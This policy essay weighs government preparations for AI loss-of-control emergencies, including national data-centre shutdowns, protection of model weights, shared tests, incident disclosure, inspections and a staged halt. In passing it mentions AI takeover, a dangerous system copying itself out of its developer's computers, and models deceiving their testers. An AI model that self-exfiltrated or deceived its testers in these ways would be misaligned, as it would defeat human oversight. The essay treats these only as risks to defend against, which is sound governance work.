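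Carlsmith accepts that the costs of restraining AI development could outweigh the benefits for every form of restraint actually on offer, even while serious risk from AI remained. Besides his fears about concentrated power and authoritarian rivals, he warns that restraint could provoke a backlash, and that unused advances could pile up during a pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to them. Having the option of restraint lets governments weigh these costs later, with better evidence.

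But a brake that exists can be misused before anyone needs it. A preparation is therefore worth making early only if it is reasonably safe to hold, which three questions can help to establish:

- Does it help in a fast takeover, a gradual loss of control and a multipolar conflict?
- What could a rival state, or a ruler at home, do with it?
- Can governments withdraw it if it proves harmful?

### Stopping one's own data centres

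A government can prepare to shut down data centres on its own territory without other states' cooperation. It would need a list of large sites, officials with clear authority to order a shutdown, agreements with the operators, a way to cut power or network connections by hand, and regular drills. Participants in the RAND exercise thought the American government's present ability to do this with vehicles, robots and infrastructure was poor.

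National readiness helps most in a fast takeover that begins at home. It also helps in a multipolar conflict, because a government that loses control of an AI system could stop it before it damaged a rival. The rival would also find the government's warning easier to believe if the government had already stopped the system. National readiness does little against a gradual loss of control.

Backup systems help more widely. If hospitals, banks and power companies can keep working without AI, a government can order a shutdown without halting those services, a cyberattack does less harm, and some people still know how to do the work. Firms under competitive pressure will be tempted to let those skills lapse, so governments would probably have to require and test them. Backups could weaken a joint licensing scheme, though, because the state with the best ones would have the most to gain from refusing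 to renew the licences.

National readiness gives no country control over a rival's machines. A ruler could use the shutdown power to close a critic's servers, so the law should limit it to large data centres and require a judge to confirm each order within days. A country that hosts computing for others could also cut off its foreign customers, which would give a country with many data centres real leverage over the states that rent from it. A legislature can repeal the power without any other state's agreement.

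The serious weakness of a national switch is that it does nothing about a state that refuses to use its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Carlsmith likewise argues that any leader that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead.

In the earlier invented example of three governments that share a switch, each government supports a necessary stop with probability 0.8. With a joint switch that needs two signatures, a needed stop fails 10.4% of the time. Under national control, it fails 20% of the time if the dangerous system runs in one country, because only that country has to act, and 48.8% of the time if the system has spread to all three, because all three have to act. National control does eliminate the 2.8% chance that two governments wrongly stop a third. The 0.8 may be too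 high, because the government that hosts a dangerous project often hopes to profit from it. If that government had only a 50% chance of acting, half of the needed stops would fail.

### Protecting model weights

Protecting a model's weights early keeps more choices open, because a company can relax its security at any time but nobody can recall a stolen file. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished system without paying to train it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of both weights and algorithmic techniques.

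Good security makes it harder for a dangerous system to copy itself out of its developer's computers, and for criminals to run one with the safeguards removed. It can also make conflict between rivals less likely. In the game Intelligence Rising, one side often led in hacking while the other led in AI research, so a theft on the final turn could suddenly erase the research lead and leave both sides rushing to respond. However, security does not prevent a gradual loss of control, and it may keep the strongest systems in the hands of a few firms.

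The same security would also help hide a secret project. A government breaking a halt would want to keep foreign spies out, and outsiders could not easily tell its precautions from an honest company's. Better security may therefore ease fears of theft but raise fears about what the other side is hiding. Companies could also misuse it by treating accident reports and test results as security secrets.

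A state could partly reconcile secrecy with monitoring by declaring that a project exists while protecting its contents. It could disclose the site, the number of chips and the size of each training run but keep the weights and methods closed, much as managed access lets chemical inspectors check a plant without reading its papers. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest that rivals could also write common standards for protecting weights without describing their own defences. Countries have done something similar with encryption standards. Independent checkers might then confirm that a company met the standard without handling its weights.

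The United States set a precedent for helping a rival secure a dangerous technology in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both sides gained from avoiding an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI security may be harder to share, because a detailed description of a defence can show an attacker where to look for gaps.

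### Sharing tests without sharing abilities

If two governments test AI systems in different ways, each may dismiss the other's warnings. Shared tests would give them common evidence about danger, which would help both in a fast AI takeover and in a rivalry between governments. But a rival can also learn from a good test how to build a stronger system.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety: verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure and testing. They assessed each area for four risks:

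- It might advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world.
- It might help a rival catch up.
- It might expose other national secrets.
- It might give a partner an opening for sabotage.

They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and testing, though they don't think rivals should avoid cooperating on the last two.

Testing is difficult because it involves elicitation, which means trying to draw out a system's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. One early technique, telling a language model to think step by step, greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their models. A rival who learned a new technique from a shared test could do the same. A numerical score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target to work towards.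 Some tests, such as those for cyberattacks, may rely on secret information.

Leaving out the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities makes a test safer to share but less reliable. Suppose governments treat a model as dangerous if it can complete at least half of a set of harmful tasks. One model completes 30% when testers ask plainly and 60% when they use the best techniques. If the shared test included only plain questions, governments would classify that model as safe.

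Tests for false or biased content raise fewer problems because they don't require military secrets, so rivals can share them more easily than other tests. They matter most for a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems shape what people believe, and are least useful against a takeover. They also carry a political risk, because a government that decides which answers count as false can use the tests to promote censorship.

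Governments can share part of a test by exchanging the software that runs it and keeping the hardest questions private. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, has already tried joint testing with software from Britain and Singapore. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would run its own tests and could give member states a summary, but no state would gain access to another's models. This would reduce what rivals learn from each other but concentrate the knowledge in one body, which both sides would have to trust.

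Governments can't withdraw a method once they have shared it, whatever the arrangement. Shared protocols are safer because they mostly contain what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would let countries compare their records without disclosing how any system works. States may still try to write standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese influence over telecommunications standards, though they consider such misuse an exception.

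Their assessment relies on expert judgement and does not weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. None of the more than twenty researchers worked at a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. Both sides are at least familiar with cooperation between scientists. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers who publish on AI safety.

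### Warning privately, then publishing

Accident reports could follow a timetable set in advance, so that nobody has to approve each release. The developer or its government would privately warn the people at risk as soon as it discovered an incident, then publish an account after a fixed period, such as 45 days. Without a fixed date, officials with something to hide can always find a reason to wait. The disclosures about the Hugging Face intrusion roughly followed this pattern, but no rule had set the dates.

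Reporting AI incidents confidentially first and publishing accounts later helps in all three scenarios. In an emergency, defenders can act before hostile readers learn the details. If one rival's accident harms another, the victim hears about it from the government responsible. Over the years, the published accounts let the public see slow trends. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which leave out whatever companies don't disclose.

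The private stage is the weak point because a rival's intelligence service could use the warning to attack, as critics suspect Chinese agencies of doing with reports of software flaws. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 10 recipients and 45% with 30. The method should therefore go only to those who can repair the flaw or who face immediate harm from it.

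A single disclosure deadline will suit few incidents well. Forty-five days is too long if several companies are running the same faulty system, and too short if nobody can repair the fault. A software maker can usually issue a patch, but a model's tendency to deceive its testers may last until researchers invent a better training method. One solution is to publish the event and its consequences on the fixed date, and withhold the method for longer only if an independent reviewer agrees, with a new decision every few months. This would reduce the conflict but not end it, because the reviewer could keep extending the secrecy indefinitely.

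A timetable also doesn't settle what officials should tell the public during the emergency. In two of the RAND exercises, participants agreed they needed a plan for this but disagreed about its content. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared citizens would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Governments can repeal a publication rule that works badly, but repealing it won't make the published information secret again.

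### Checking without a switch

Rivals could let each other check large data centres without giving anyone the power to stop them. Aarne and Petrie thought that such an agreement would probably last longer than one with automatic enforcement. It would be most useful in a multipolar conflict. It would warn of a takeover but provide no way to stop one, and it would reveal little about a gradual loss of control.

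Bucknall and colleagues consider joint research on verification one of the safer kinds of cooperation, because confirming a claim about a system rarely teaches anyone how to improve it. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The sensors had an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. The main danger in joint verification research is that one partner hides a flaw in the checking system and later uses it to fake compliance. Developers could publish the design and pay outsiders to look for flaws, but the outsiders might not find them all.

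Inspectors who discover cheating may be unable to do anything about it. In the game Intelligence Rising, cheating became harder when players had put more effort into verification, yet most agreements still had at least one defector. The other states could impose sanctions, sabotage the defector's project or join the race, but sabotage and racing could cause the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

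Combining verification with each state's readiness to shut down its own AI chips would close part of this gap. A state accused of cheating could switch off the suspect chips itself and let inspectors confirm it, so its rivals would not need the power to do so. But this works only if the accused state is willing to stop, so it would help with misunderstandings and accidents but not with a state determined to cheat.

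Either side can send inspectors home, but its rival will still know where its data centres are. After the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, a weaker state would have reason to treat revealing those locations as a permanent disadvantage.

### Powers that expire

A narrow mandate with an end date limits what a ruler can do with an emergency power, and is the most direct protection against that power slowly becoming a normal way of governing. For example, governments might authorise inspections only at sites with more than 10,000 chips, and only for five years. To continue or expand the inspections, officials would have to make the case again in public.

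Scher and colleagues chose almost the opposite for their draft halt. The agreement would have no end date, though member states would review it every three years. A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could still face military action. These terms protect the halt from a sudden collapse, but a state that left would lose its advanced AI industry, so it is hard to call the arrangement reversible.

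Even so, a treaty without an end date can fail. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, and that the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

A regime with an end date may lapse just when people need it. If governments renewed a mandate 90% of the time, one that came up every two years would have a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals over 20 years, compared with about 66% for one that came up every five years. Elections add to the risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change of party in the White House could disrupt agreements, although even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to the other's. Every renewal also gives a reluctant state a chance to demand something in return for its vote.

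Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by deciding what happens when each power expires. When emergency secrecy expired, the records would open automatically. An emergency shutdown order would expire unless a court or legislature renewed it, and if it expired, the machines could run again. Basic checks between rival states would continue unless those states voted to end them. The hardest case is a shutdown order that expires while the dangerous system still exists, because the renewal requirement that protects citizens could then let the system restart.

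### A halt in stages

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might build up to their agreement. They present the following six stages as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking AI hardware and researching verification.
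2. Senior officials open secure channels. Each side confidentially lists its most consequential AI systems every year, with their purpose, their hardware and the location of data centres, but not their weights or algorithms. Both give notice before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on AI safety, economic disruption, misuse and the concentration of power.
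6. Someone builds superintelligence, using the solutions that this work produced.

The early steps match Carlsmith's case for building the brakes. If governments stopped after the third stage, they would still have working channels, tested inspection methods and a better idea of where the chips were. Exchanging data-centre locations would be the first step they could not undo. The full agreement would be the real commitment, because a state could leave it only by giving up its chips.

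Governments can begin some preparations without a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest setting up hotlines, practising responses to AI incidents, and testing verification with satellite images and other open sources. They also advise against building hidden data centres, because these would make a later agreement harder to verify.

A staged plan may be too slow if a fast takeover comes before the two countries finish negotiating. It might also make governments complacent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes saw players take strong action on AI safety early in the game and then turn to other goals. A state could also collect its rival's disclosures in the second stage and leave before any limits applied. Governments therefore have reason to begin with measures that help even if the next stage never comes, such as backup systems, national shutdown readiness and a common definition of an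 incident.

### Comparing the preparations

In the table below, a preparation avoids a conflict if it works without the power that causes the harm. A national off switch, for example, can stop a country's own runaway system without giving anyone control over a rival's chips. A preparation reduces a conflict if the harmful use remains possible but becomes less likely or less serious. It moves a conflict if solving one problem creates another elsewhere. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments and exercises above, since nobody has tested these measures in a real AI catastrophe.

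| Effect on the conflict | Preparation | Where it helps | What a rival or ruler could still do | Can governments withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids it | Backup systems that work without AI | All three scenarios | Bargain harder over a shared switch | Yes |
| Avoids it | Common definition of an AI incident | All three scenarios | Shape the definition to suit its own companies | Yes |
| Avoids it | Each state's ability to stop its own data centres | Fast takeover and accidents between rivals | Cut off critics or foreign customers, or refuse to stop | Yes |
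| Reduces it | Private warning, then publication after a fixed delay | All three scenarios | Exploit the flaw during the delay | The rule, but not what is already public |
| Reduces it | Verification without enforcement | Mainly multipolar conflict | Use declared sites as targets, or cheat and refuse to stop | The inspections, but not the knowledge gained |
| Moves it from theft to suspicion | Protection of model weights | Fast takeover and multipolar conflict | Hide a secret project | Yes |
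| Moves it from distrust to leaked abilities | Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Fast takeover and multipolar conflict | Use the techniques to build stronger systems | No |
| Moves it from lasting abuse to sudden lapse | Narrow mandates that expire | Mainly gradual loss of control | Block renewal, or demand a price for it | Yes, by letting them lapse |
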